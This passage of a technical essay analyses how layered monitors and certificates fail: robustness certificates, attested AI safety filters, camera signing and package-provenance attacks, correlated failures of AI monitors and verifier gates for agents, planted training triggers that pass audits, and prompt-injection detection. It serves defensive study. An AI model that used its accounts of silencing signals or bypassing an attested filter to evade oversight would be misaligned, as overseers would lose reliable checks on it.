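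Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted class. Withholding only the radius isn't enough, because anyone who has the class probabilities and σ can calculate it. They didn't test how well this recommendation works. Yao's experiments with image verifiers suggest that it would slow attackers but not stop them, since yes/no answers were often sufficient to plan an attack.

### What a radius is good for

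Cullen and colleagues (2025) conclude that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They argue that a certificate shows only the distance to the nearest input with a different label, so it can't show whether someone has already altered the input being certified. They think users can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. But flagging uncertified images may not help much against the Shadow Attack. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the attacked images had certified radii averaging 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so this rule would have caught very few of them.

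This criticism is right about individual inputs, but certificates are more useful for choosing a classifier in advance. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. These figures are lower bounds on accuracy against any attacker who starts from images like those in the test set and makes only edits shorter than the radius. Calculating them requires the correct labels, which a monitor doesn't have when a new upload arrives. They also don't cover longer edits that people still fail to notice, which the Shadow Attack shows are possible.

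More recent work still certifies only that a label is stable, not that it is correct. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), from November, treats a certificate as a yes-or-no decision about whether the prediction could change within a preset radius. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies the two-class formula to a task that suits it better, matching uploads against a registered image using perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that change little when an image changes little. If an upload matches and has a certificate, no edit smaller than the radius R can turn the match into a non-match. The method also makes a small, imperceptible change to the registered image before publication, which can enlarge the radius. The certificate addresses the main worry in this task, that someone will slightly alter a known image to avoid a match, but it doesn't show that the match was correct.

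### A safety filter that really ran

Attestations leave a similar gap. The safety filter that Jin and colleagues attested missed nearly half of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was safe. They also tried a fact-checking filter, which missed 19% of false answers.

The attestation doesn't even fully establish that this filter ran. In these experiments, the measured program sent its requests to Llama Guard 3 through an outside service, so the attestation covered the instructions for calling the filter model but not the model that answered. Users must decide separately whether to trust that service. The developer's agent loads after the measurement, which keeps its design private. If the measured program let the agent run its own commands inside the protected area, the agent could bypass the filter while the attestation stayed valid. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only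 prompts from the developer, not executable code.

They also warn against advertising the attestation as proof of safety, and advise users to insist on filters that a wider community has tested. The attestation does rule out one kind of fraud, in which a developer advertises a filter and never runs it. The overhead seems reasonable for that purpose. Running inside the protected area made filtering and responses 25% to 38% slower, and producing the attestation took another tenth of a second. The server cost about 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

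To find out whether a certificate's true statement supports the conclusion drawn from it, a tester should try to build something bad for which the statement still holds. For a robustness certificate, the tester should search for inputs that get a wrong label with a large certified radius, and can then report how many attacked inputs and how many good inputs clear the monitor's minimum radius. For an attested filter, the tester should give someone a copy of the filter and ask them to find harmful responses that get through. If the tester succeeds, the monitor can still use the certificate, but only as evidence for the narrow statement it certifies.

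### A signature on the wrong object

A signature can be cryptographically valid and still cover something its issuer never meant to sign. In August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a media file came from and how it has changed. Nikon said this would let users "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera" (Nikon, 2025).

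About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera would sign a picture it hadn't taken. The photographer Adam Horshack had found the flaw in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several images into one. The mode accepted an image from a second camera that couldn't sign images, and the Z6 III signed the result. Nikon confirmed a problem on September 4 and suspended the service.

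According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Horshack then used an AI image generator to make a picture of a pug flying an airplane, put it into Nikon's raw file format and passed it through the same mode. The camera signed an exact digital copy of the generated picture. This was worse than photographing a screen, which can leave visible traces such as glare or a pixel pattern.

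The signature correctly showed that the camera had signed the file, and no one had forged it or stolen a key, but users took it to mean that the camera's sensor had captured the scene. Nikon's design was supposed to ensure that the camera signed only images its own sensor had captured, and one shooting mode broke that guarantee. The service was still in beta, so the flaw isn't good evidence of how reliable signing cameras are in general.

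Attestations can have the same weakness. The scheme of Jin and colleagues normally ties its signature to both the user's request and the agent's response, but it also allows a version that covers only the response. Suppose an agent answers "Yes, that is safe" to a question about drinking tap water. In the response-only version, a dishonest developer could show that answer and its valid attestation next to a question about mixing two medicines. A user who relies on the attestation should therefore check that it also covers the question.

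Testers can look for this kind of failure by swapping the object and checking whether verification fails, but the timing of the swap matters. Verification caught all the tampering that Jin and colleagues tried. It would presumably also have caught similar tampering with a signed Nikon photograph, because changing a pixel after signing breaks the signature. Horshack, however, made his swap before the camera signed anything. Testers should therefore list every route by which data can reach the signing step, including unusual modes, imported files and cached data, and try to send the wrong object through each one.

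### A careless issuer

The certificates in the Shadow Attack were true, but a faulty certifier can issue false ones. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a coding mistake in a published certifier that made it certify any input whose class scores were all equal. Such an input lies on the boundary between classes, where the slightest edit could change the label, so it should never get a certificate.

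An attacker who knows the network's parameters can search for an input that makes every score zero. Tobler et al. did this on three standard image datasets and obtained certificates for any radius they chose. The mathematical theory behind the certifier was sound. Ordinary test photographs would hardly ever produce exactly equal scores, so normal use would probably not have exposed the bug. Their remedy is a certifier with a machine-checked proof that its code implements the theory correctly. A simpler first check is to give a certificate issuer cases it should refuse, especially ties, empty inputs and values at the edge of the allowed range.

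### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Software registries use certificates called provenance attestations to record which source repository and automated build process produced a package. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. The record in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), reports that they were all published within about six minutes and describes them as credential-stealing malware.

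SLSA (2026), the project behind a build security standard, confirmed that the packages carried valid attestations and explained how the attacker got them. The attacker proposed a change to the packages' source code. A misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code with the source repository's own privileges, and this code planted malicious files in a cache that the release workflow later loaded. There, the malicious code read an identity token from memory, which the attacker used to publish the packages and sign their attestations. The attestations named the correct repository, workflow and branch, so someone who checked the signature and compared the builder with the expected one would have accepted every package.

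Several news reports said that the attestations met SLSA's Level 3. The SLSA project disagrees, because Level 3 requires builds to be isolated from one another and unable to access signing credentials. It says that the built-in provenance of npm, the registry that hosted the packages, provides only Level 2, and that a Level 3 platform would have blocked the poisoned cache. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but the written requirements do rule out each step the attacker needed after the first. A valid attestation doesn't by itself show users how well its issuer protects the signing process.

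Both workflow runs that published the malicious packages failed, because the project's own tests caught a problem after the attacker had already used the stolen token to publish them. SLSA estimates that an alert on packages published during failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. Such an alert is an easy and useful extra check but not a complete defense, since an attacker who knew about it could presumably let the run finish normally.

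A second attack three weeks later looks almost identical from the outside. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), malware in a code editor extension compromised a GitHub account on May 29. Attackers used the account to push malicious code into Red Hat's repositories, and 32 packages reached the registry. Red Hat found that none of its products contained them. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, reported that the malicious changes had bypassed code review and that the packages carried valid SLSA provenance.

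The attestations were accurate in this case too, since Red Hat's pipeline had built the packages. But the two attacks call for different remedies. Better isolation would have stopped the TanStack attack, and an independent rebuild from the published source would probably have exposed it, because a clean machine would have produced different files. Isolation would not have stopped the Red Hat attack, because the malware came from the source repositories, and a rebuild would probably have reproduced it. The Red Hat attestations lacked evidence that someone had reviewed the code, which SLSA covers in a separate part of its standard.

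### Testing the issuer

A tester should begin by asking what an adversary would have to control to get something bad certified. For a signing camera, this includes the firmware and every file the camera can import. For a software package, it includes the accounts that can change the source, the machines that run the build, any cache they share and the signing credentials. The monitor's operator may not be able to inspect all of these, but can ask the issuer which ones it isolates and who has verified that isolation. If the issuer can't answer, the operator should give its certificates less weight.

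The tester should then try the attacks that seem most plausible, in a copy of the system where they can do no harm. The aim is to learn whether a stranger's proposed change can affect the release process, and whether code running in a build can read the signing credentials or publish a package before the project's own tests have finished. All three were possible in the TanStack attack.

The operator also needs a way to stop trusting an issuer. Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued for the Z6III, but PetaPixel found that this had less effect than users might expect. Cameras that already held a certificate could go on signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. The standard C2PA toolkit could check whether a certificate was still valid, but the available validation tools didn't do so by default and continued to approve Horshack's images. The images failed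 when someone turned the check on. An operator can test a monitor for this problem by giving it a file signed with a revoked certificate and seeing whether it accepts the file.

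## Choosing a second signal that fails for a different reason

Suppose the platform adds a second signal to the upload monitor. This signal also misses 10% of bad uploads, and the monitor flags an upload when either signal does. A bad upload gets through only if both signals miss it, so the benefit depends on how much their misses overlap.

### The arithmetic of overlapping misses

Let m₁ and m₂ be the two miss rates, and let r be the correlation between the misses, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The covariance of the misses is the joint miss rate minus m₁m₂. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, each of the form √(m(1−m)), gives r. Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

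$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two signals each miss 10% of bad uploads and their misses have correlation r, the fraction that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09r. If the misses are uncorrelated, 1% of bad uploads get through. If r is 0.5, 5.5% get through, so adding the second signal helps half as much. If r is 1, the second signal adds nothing.

The correlation between two signals' misses can mislead when their miss rates differ. If the first signal has a miss rate of 10% and the second 30%, a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 9.9%, so the second signal catches almost nothing that the first one missed. The share of the first signal's misses that the second also misses is a more useful measure. In this example, that share is 99%. For two signals with 10% miss rates, it is 10% if they are independent and 55% if their correlation is 0.5.

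In practice, errors can overlap heavily. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) measured two AI triage agents that were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of cases. Both were wrong on 13.4%, which matches the formula with the measured correlation of 0.61.

Two signals raise fewer false alarms when they wrongly flag the same uploads. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out that positive correlation hurts when two redundant checks must both fail to cause harm, but helps when any single failure is enough. In the upload monitor, a bad upload gets through only if both signals miss it, but either signal can raise a false alarm on its own. If each signal wrongly flags 1% of good uploads, the pair raises 197 false alarms a day when these errors are independent and 99 when they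 coincide.

Low correlation alone doesn't make a signal worth adding. A coin toss is independent of everything, and adding one would reduce the joint miss rate to 5% but also raise about 5,000 false alarms a day. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in groups of AI monitors. The average correlation between monitors barely predicted how much combining them helped. Weak monitors had the most varied errors but detected little, while stronger monitors tended to make similar errors. Selecting monitors for uncorrelated errors didn't produce a group that beat the best single monitor. In an earlier study, groups did beat single monitors, so the paper recommends measuring the gain again with monitors as capable as the ones in use.

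### Independence that disappears under attack

A measured correlation applies only to the cases it was measured on. Suppose the upload monitor's two signals each miss 10% of ordinary bad uploads, independently of each other, but 20 of the 100 daily bad uploads now come from someone who can fool both. Those 20 all get through, along with about one of the other 80, so the joint miss rate is 20.8% instead of 1%. Across all 100, each signal misses 28% and the correlation between their misses is 0.64, although neither signal has changed. Last year's tests would not have shown this because they didn't include that person's uploads.

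If both signals measure the same thing, the adversary may need only one edit to evade them. If they measure different things, a separate edit for each may work just as well. Each signal's own miss rate on the adversary's uploads then rises to 100%, so correlation between the signals isn't really the problem.

Which signals fail together can also depend on the attacker's goal. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) studies AI monitors that approve or reject payments, each reading one of three sources of information. In a pilot, attackers could make one document-reading monitor approve fraud only through the documents, and the other document-reading monitors failed along with it. But notes in a payment's written justification could make the same monitor reject good payments, and these notes also fooled monitors that read the other sources. Grouping the monitors by source would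 have predicted the shared false approvals but not the shared false rejections.

### A product bound for several verifiers

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) extends the calculation to several verifiers. It covers AI agents that act on what they see on a screen. Such an agent could pay the wrong account if it misreads a page or if someone has manipulated the page. In the paper's design, the agent proposes an action, and a separate gate allows it only if verifiers confirm the facts that make it safe. One verifier reads the page's code, another recognizes text in the displayed image, and a third reads the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers supply to screen readers.

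If εᵢ is the chance that verifier i accepts a false claim, and the verifiers err independently, the chance that they all accept it is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{all}} \le \prod_i \varepsilon_i$$

Three verifiers with 10% error rates would together accept one false claim in a thousand if their errors were independent as a set. The paper assumes only that each pair of verifiers is independent, which is enough for a bound on two verifiers but not on three. Suppose two verifiers each accept a false claim on the toss of a separate coin, and a third accepts whenever the first two give the same answer. Every pair is independent, but all three accept a false claim a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if the whole set were independent.

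The gate accepts a claim about where something came from only if at least one verifier reports a trusted source and none reports an untrusted one. A verifier that gives no answer doesn't block the claim. The bound is the product of the error rates of the verifiers that do answer, so if only one answers, the bound is just that verifier's error rate. An adversary might therefore gain as much by keeping a verifier from answering as by fooling it.

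The tests give good evidence for using more than one verifier. In 400 attacks on the accessibility tree, the accessibility-tree verifier accepted the false claim every time, but the gate blocked every attack, presumably because another verifier rejected the claim. When the gate used only one verifier, 40% of attacks based on a false belief succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked two verifiers at once, one based on text recognition and the other on the accessibility tree. Without protections, each verifier accepted every false claim on its own, and all 100 joint attacks succeeded. The product bound was still correct, but it was 1 × 1 = 1. With the protections in place, none of 300 joint attacks did. The researchers conclude that each verifier has to be hard to fool by itself, and that independence can't make up for weak ones. The protected system's results cover only the attacks they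 tried. In a separate stress test, 428 of 600 attacks on a page's structural metadata got past the parser.

The bound becomes too optimistic when one adversary controls the inputs to both verifiers. This is normal on a malicious web page, whose author writes the code that determines both the image and the accessibility tree. The design therefore also relies on things the page's author can't edit: the user's instruction, the browser's own record of where the page came from, and a list of approved sites stored elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues say the bound no longer applies if the adversary controls the browser's record as well.

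### Counting witnesses

Jia and colleagues suggest that investigators judging media should group signals that share a training source, an issuer or a vulnerability, and should not count agreement within a group as independent confirmation. By the same reasoning, two records stored in one registry belong in the same group, because anyone who can alter the registry can alter both.

A newsroom might receive a clip that passes four checks. Two are detectors trained on the same collection of fakes, so they may miss the same ones. The other two are an invisible watermark and a signed production record, which the newsroom looks up in one company's registry, so they may also fail together. If each check misses 10% of fakes, as many as one fake in 100 could pass all four, even if the detectors and the registry checks fail independently of each other. Treating all four checks as independent would put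 the rate at one in 10,000.

The TanStack packages' valid provenance added no protection, because the same stolen token allowed both publishing and signing.

According to Jia and colleagues, signals support one another best when they observe different parts of the process, such as a detector that reads the pixels and a signed record from the service that made the file. A builder can apply this advice before having any data on how often the signals fail together. But the builder will catch only the dependencies someone already knows about, so it is still worth measuring how often the failures overlap.

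### Truthful reports of an induced condition

Separate issuers and sound cryptography can't help against an adversary who controls the condition being measured. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes this problem in mobile networks where a learned program balances load between cells. A monitor tracks the load and switches control to a simpler, verified program if a cell approaches overload. Many of the monitor's measurements come from handsets. Someone who owns enough handsets can create a real radio condition that the devices report truthfully, so every cryptographic check passes.

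The monitor can contain this adversary, since it still reads the true load and can hand over control in time. But an authentic report doesn't show whether the condition arose naturally. Al-Eryani's theorems concern a different adversary, who can make up to q measurement channels report anything. They assume noiseless measurements and a monitor that interrupts the learned program only once the load has left a set range. Such a monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the load in every cell can still be worked out after removing any 2q channels. This requirement is called 2q-sparse observability.

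A simpler case shows why the number is 2q and not q. Suppose two counters measure the same load, and at most one of them is false. If they read 40% and 95%, you can't tell which is right. If a third counter reads 40% and there is still at most one false counter, the 95% reading must be false. In general, two rival explanations can each require a different set of q channels to be false, so the evidence that decides between them has to come from outside all 2q.

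Al-Eryani simulated a ring of six cells with six handset channels and two counters inside the base stations. This network could tolerate one corrupted channel. When the attacker corrupted two, a monitor that settled on the attacker's preferred explanation never handed over control, and the deviation in load reached 53 times the safe limit. A monitor that acted whenever any remaining explanation was dangerous kept the network safe, but it could be forced to hand over control whenever the attacker chose.

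With a third base-station counter, the monitor could work out the load from the counters alone, so it still worked even if all six handset channels were false. This one extra signal outside the adversary's reach helped more than any number of extra handset reports could. The number of counters needed depends on the network, and noise in real measurements requires an additional safety margin. Position also matters, though not in an obvious way. Two adjacent counters tolerated more corruption than two placed as far apart as possible.

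Al-Eryani applies the same argument to monitors that judge AI agents only by their messages. Such a monitor has no channel outside the agents' reach, so it can't guarantee safety if even one channel is corrupt.

### Nine counters on one route

A monitor may appear to have many signals when they all arrive by the same route. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) presents a classifier that could help a regulator or cloud provider tell whether a GPU, the type of chip used for most AI work, is training a model. It uses nine built-in readings taken once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. It was 98.2% accurate across nine GPU models.

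Rahman and Tajdari stress that this result holds only if the readings are trustworthy. Someone who controls the software that returns them can forge all nine at once, perhaps by replaying the readings from a permitted job. They therefore list three protections that the hardware must provide:

- The monitoring software needs a way to read the counters that the operator can't tamper with.
- A key built into the hardware must sign the readings, with a safeguard against replaying old ones.
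- The hardware must check the monitoring software as it starts, so that nobody can substitute a classifier that calls everything harmless.

How much of this is necessary depends on the adversary. A customer who rents a GPU normally controls neither the host operating system nor the hardware, so the provider can read the counters directly. A data center's owner controls all the software, so a regulator monitoring that owner would need the hardware protections.

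An external power meter is a natural second signal. Rahman and Tajdari used one to check the reported power draw of 49 workloads on a desktop computer. A sealed meter could expose forged readings because the software that reports the counters can't change it. But it wouldn't help much against someone who keeps the real power draw low by alternating training with idle time. The meter and the counters would agree, so the classifier would still have to recognize the disguised training. Training takes about three times as much computation per token (a word or piece of a word) as running the finished model, so an evader can spread out the energy use but can't avoid it.

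### Uncorrelated under natural stress

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that weakly correlated signals can add information. Its classifiers predicted which Telegram messages people would forward and which climate posts on Reddit would attract attention. One certificate checked coverage, which is how often the model's set of plausible answers contained the right one. The other checked how far the features the model relied on had drifted from a reference profile, with 0 meaning no drift. To pass both, a model needed coverage of at least 0.88 and drift of at most 0.20.

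The table shows the results for Telegram.

| Change in conditions | Coverage | Explanation drift |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from May instead of January | Fell from 0.93 to 0.82 | Hardly changed |
| 300 training examples instead of 4,000 | Hardly changed | Rose from 0.13 to 0.33 |
| A cue planted in up to 80% of one class's training messages | Stayed at about 0.90 | Rose from 0.10 to 0.18 |

The first two rows describe natural stress, and each certificate detected a problem that the other missed. The correlation between their safety margins was only −0.20 on Telegram and −0.02 on Reddit. On Reddit, both signals together explained 67% of the variation in the model's true error, compared with 57% for the prediction-side signal alone.

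In the attack in the last row, the researchers planted a rare cue in the training messages to teach the model to associate it with forwarding. They could then add the cue to any message, and the model misclassified 88% of these messages, compared with 28% before the attack. Its measured accuracy rose from 73% to 89%, and both certificates still passed. The explanation signal moved in the right direction, so a stricter limit might have caught the attack, but it might also have rejected honest models trained on few examples. In a similar test on a language model, neither signal reacted while the attack's success rate approached 100%. The audit used only text without the trigger.

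Shakhovska and colleagues also prove that two models can agree on every measure computed from their test predictions and still behave very differently later. They constructed such a pair, whose accuracies were 82% and 41% once a previously inactive feature appeared. Accuracy, calibration and coverage are all computed from test predictions, so combining them wouldn't expose a planted trigger that is absent from the test data. Inspecting how the model works internally might, but only if the inspection covers the part that responds to the trigger.

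### Making evasion cost more

Prompt injection is text written to make a language model disobey its operator. Existing detectors mostly look for known phrases, compare the text with past attacks, or use a trained classifier. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) argues for detectors that use different mechanisms, on the grounds that an adversary would find it harder to evade several unrelated mechanisms at once than a stronger version of one. Small tests of Munirathinam's tool give this some support but are too limited to settle the question.

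The argument is plausible, but it depends on whether the evasions interfere with one another. In the two-feature upload monitor, the uploader got a synthetic clip accepted by raising its noise n from 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose the platform adds a rule that flags any clip with n above 0.8, because genuine clips are rarely that noisy. Adding noise is no longer enough, because at n = 0.8 the clip has z = 0.2 and the original score still flags it. The uploader must also blur the clip to lower its artifact strength a from 0.9 to just under 0.85.

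The new rule does what Munirathinam hopes, because the edit that defeats one check triggers the other. But adding a slight blur takes hardly any extra work. A soundtrack check might make more work for the uploader, even though the noise edit doesn't trigger it, because someone would have to forge the sound separately. The number of different mechanisms matters less than the total work needed to get past them while keeping the clip convincing.

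### A checklist for the second signal

A signal can also lose value over time: AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December, reports that several properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, including their reliance on visible reasoning. A builder should therefore repeat these checks when the monitored system changes:

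1. Does the signal use different data? Two classifiers that read the same pixels or learned from the same examples may share blind spots. The builder should collect bad cases that the existing signal misses and count how many the new one catches.
2. Does it have a different issuer? The builder should trace each certificate back to the keys, accounts and registries it depends on. If one stolen credential could produce both certificates, they count as one witness.
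3. Is it free of adversary write access? This includes the power to create the condition that the signal measures, as well as the power to edit or suppress the record. At least one signal should come from a source the adversary can't influence, or can influence only within a known limit.
4. Does it have a separate cost to forge? A tester who has already fooled the existing signal should try to fool the new one with the same item, then record the extra money, time and loss of quality. If the original edit already fools both, the extra cost is zero.

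## Combining signals and handling disagreement

Once the platform has a second signal, it needs a rule for turning two results into one decision. The rule matters most when the signals disagree, as happens when an adversary can spoof only one of them.

### Either signal or both

Suppose the upload monitor's two signals each catch 90% of bad uploads and wrongly flag 1% of good ones, and their errors are independent. As before, 100 of the day's 10,000 uploads are bad. The last column of the table shows what happens when an adversary stops one signal from flagging any bad uploads.

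| Rule | Bad uploads caught | False alarms | Caught with one signal silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one signal | 90 | 99 | 90 or 0 |
| Flag if either fires | 99 | 197 | 90 |
| Flag only if both fire | 81 | 1 | 0 |

Accepting an upload only if both checks pass is the same rule as flagging it if either check fires. Engineers call this an AND rule when they think about acceptance and an OR rule when they think about flags, so the names are easy to mix up. If a builder has heard that AND is safer and therefore flags an upload only when both checks fire, an attacker can defeat the monitor by spoofing one signal.

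The "either" rule makes false accusations easier, because someone can get a rival's genuine footage flagged by triggering only one signal. Under the "both" rule, they would have to trigger both.

The table slightly understates how well the "both" rule can perform, because that rule raises hardly any false alarms and could use looser thresholds. Suppose the platform tunes each rule to raise 99 false alarms a day, and that scores follow bell curves of equal width. Each signal can then flag 10% of good uploads under "both" but only 0.5% under "either". Without an attack, the two rules catch almost the same number of bad uploads, about 98 each. If an attacker silences one signal, "either" still catches 85 and "both" catches none.

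### What a silent signal is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how many times more often a result occurs among bad uploads than among good ones. For independent signals with results s₁ and s₂, the ratios multiply:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(s_1 \mid \text{bad})}{\Pr(s_1 \mid \text{good})} \times \frac{\Pr(s_2 \mid \text{bad})}{\Pr(s_2 \mid \text{good})}$$

In this example, 1% of uploads are bad, and two signals with independent errors each fire on 90% of bad uploads and 1% of good ones. A signal that fires multiplies the odds that an upload is bad by 0.9/0.01 = 90, and one that doesn't fire multiplies them by 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1. The odds start at 1 to 99. If one signal fires and the other doesn't, they rise to about 9 to 99, a chance of 8.4%. If both fire, the chance is 98.8%. When the error rates are correct, no rule catches more bad uploads at the same false-positive rate than flagging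 the uploads whose odds are multiplied the most.

The calculation treats a signal's silence as evidence that an upload is good, and here silence cuts the odds that the upload is bad by a factor of ten. But if an adversary can silence that signal at will, its silence is not evidence either way, and its likelihood ratio should be about 1. When the other signal fires, the chance that the upload is bad is then about 48%, not 8.4%. A monitor that blocks anything above 40% would accept the upload at 8.4% but block it at 48%.

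### Five signals that did worse than two

A weighted sum has the same weakness in a less visible form. Ootani (2026), in *Graduated Trust Gating for IoT Location Verification*, used one to check the positions that phones report, which anyone can fake with ordinary developer settings. Five signals each give a value from 0 (suspicious) to 1 (normal):

- the speed between consecutive positions
- the claimed accuracy, which is often implausibly good in simulators
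- impossible jumps in the recent history
- the scatter of raw GPS readings
- the distance from the position that cell towers or Wi-Fi suggest

The system multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and accepts a position if the total is at least 0.7.

Ootani tested all 31 possible sets of signals on 10,000 synthetic traces, 6,000 of which imitated spoofing. The measure was F1, which combines precision P with the share of spoofed traces caught, R:

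$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best pair, impossible jumps and the network comparison, had an F1 of 0.84. All five signals together had only 0.67.

This can happen because of how the signals are weighted. In the full set, the network comparison has a weight of 0.20. If a reported position is inconsistent with the nearby cell towers but the other four signals are normal, the total is still 0.80 and the system accepts the position. In the pair, the network comparison has a weight of 0.57, so the total drops to 0.43. A signal that can't detect a given attack still returns a high value, which raises the total as if it were evidence of honesty.

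The pair's advantage also depends on the threshold. Every honest trace scored at least 0.88, so the default threshold of 0.7 was far too lenient for all five signals. At 0.9, the five signals had an F1 of 0.94, and Ootani doesn't report how the pair did there. Going from three signals to five also improved the ranking of traces, raising the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.71 to 0.93. The extra signals evidently carried useful information that was lost at the default threshold. If a weighted sum gets worse as signals are added, it makes sense to adjust the threshold before dropping any.

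### Sending uncertain cases to a costlier check

Ootani's system lets a user proceed if the total is high, denies access if it is below 0.3, and asks for a stronger check in between. The middle option allows a strict upper threshold with fewer denials of honest users. With that threshold at 0.95, a yes/no gate denied 1.43% of honest traces, while the three-way gate denied none. Both accepted 9.1% of spoofed traces.

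These figures assume that the stronger check is always right. Ootani has in mind a cryptographic proof that a phone is within some radius of a target, without revealing the phone's exact location. But a proof computed from false coordinates doesn't show that the phone is within that radius, so the check would also need location evidence from a source the user can't fake, such as a signed beacon.

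In a test with a real phone, Ootani faked a position about 550 meters from the true one. All 60 readings passed at a threshold of 0.7, and all 60 went to the stronger check at 0.9. The higher threshold worked as intended on the faked readings, but both honest recordings from the same phone dipped to 0.88, so it would have sent them to the stronger check too. Two recordings are too few to estimate a rate, but honest users may face the stronger check more often than the synthetic traces suggest.

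The system also keeps a session blocked after a denial until the user restarts it, because a spoofer who stays put after a faked jump can soon look normal again. When Ootani faked a jump from Tokyo to Miami, the score at the moment of the jump was 0.22, and this rule blocked all 31 readings that followed.

An attacker who fools all five signals gets a high total and proceeds without facing the stronger check. Ootani suggests that even an attacker who controls all the inputs would have to face it, but that would require the operator to escalate some cases regardless of score, for instance every high-value request and a random sample of the rest.

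### One fake fingerprint

Biometric researchers found years earlier that when a system combines face and fingerprint scores, an impostor can get through by faking only one of them. In *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009) simulated an impostor who has a perfect copy of someone's fingerprint but shows their own face. The system accepted a much larger share of impostors, whether it used a weighted sum or a likelihood ratio, because the excellent fingerprint score could make up for the wrong face. A follow-up, *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, found the same when the impostor faked only the face. It also pointed out that each additional trait gives an intruder one more thing to attack.

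Even a poor fake fingerprint can fool a system that combines several biometric scores. In *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues (2011) simulated imperfect fakes against a system that accepted 1% of ordinary impostors. The system accepted more than half of impostors once the fake fingerprints' scores had moved 15% of the way from typical impostor scores to genuine ones.

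A simplified example with one fingerprint score shows why a fake can succeed by closing only a small part of the gap between impostors and genuine users. Suppose genuine users score on average 16 standard deviations above impostors. A threshold that admits 1% of impostors is only 2.3 standard deviations above the impostors' average, about 15% of the way to the genuine users' average. A fake whose average score reaches that threshold gets in about half the time. The fingerprint matcher was vulnerable partly because it separated genuine users from ordinary impostors so well.

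Those results came from simulated scores. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) used scores from actual fakes, including silicone and gelatin fingerprints and printed photographs of faces. Most fakes scored well below a perfect copy, so the 2009 assumption was too pessimistic, but one fake was still often enough to fool the combined system. The table shows the share of impostors accepted when each rule rejects 2% of genuine users.

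| Rule | Fake fingerprint, own face | Fake face, own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 23% | 15% |
| Product of scores | 23% | 5% |
| Lowest score (accept only if every check passes) | 54% | 9% |
| Likelihood ratio | 38% | 3% |
| Likelihood ratio as modified by Rodrigues and colleagues | 50% | 4% |
| Classifier trained on simulated fakes | 18% | 19% |

Without fakes, the lowest-score rule accepted 3.8% of impostors and the other rules accepted 0.4% or less. The results under attack varied widely between repetitions, often by more than ten percentage points, so the exact ranking of the rules is unreliable.

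The rule "accept only if every check passes" did worst against fake fingerprints but held up best in the upload example, probably because of how the thresholds were set. The biometric version applied one threshold to both scores and had to keep it low enough to reject only 2% of genuine users. An attacker who faked the fingerprint therefore had to pass only a lenient face check. Once one of two signals is faked, the rule catches only what the other would catch on its own.

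The modification by Rodrigues and colleagues did no better than the plain likelihood ratio in this comparison. They had designed it to account for how hard each trait is to fake, and the comparison ran it under the assumption that fakes are perfect copies. Rating that difficulty is also a problem. Rodrigues and Govindaraju acknowledged in *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks* that people had often rated it subjectively, as low, medium or high.

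A second trait can still help. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) found that systems that combine biometric traits generally, but not always, resist spoofing better than those that use only one.

### When to ignore the outlier

Replacing the sum of the scores with their median limits the influence of any one score. *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks* (Wild, Radu and colleagues, 2016) tested both rules on sets of four fingerprints and a face, with some samples replaced by fakes. It compared their equal error rates, the point at which a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of people. With the sum, the rate rose from 0% to 2.3% when one of the five samples was fake. With the median, it was higher without fakes, at 0.4%, but rose only to 0.9% with one fake and 1.2%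 with two.

The median would be a poor choice for the location system. If only the network comparison detects a false position, its low value is the outlier, and the median discards it. In the biometric system, the outlier that the median discards is the faked score. A median suits several measurements of the same thing when an adversary can fake fewer than half of them. When each signal detects a different attack, any one of them should be able to trigger the alarm alone.

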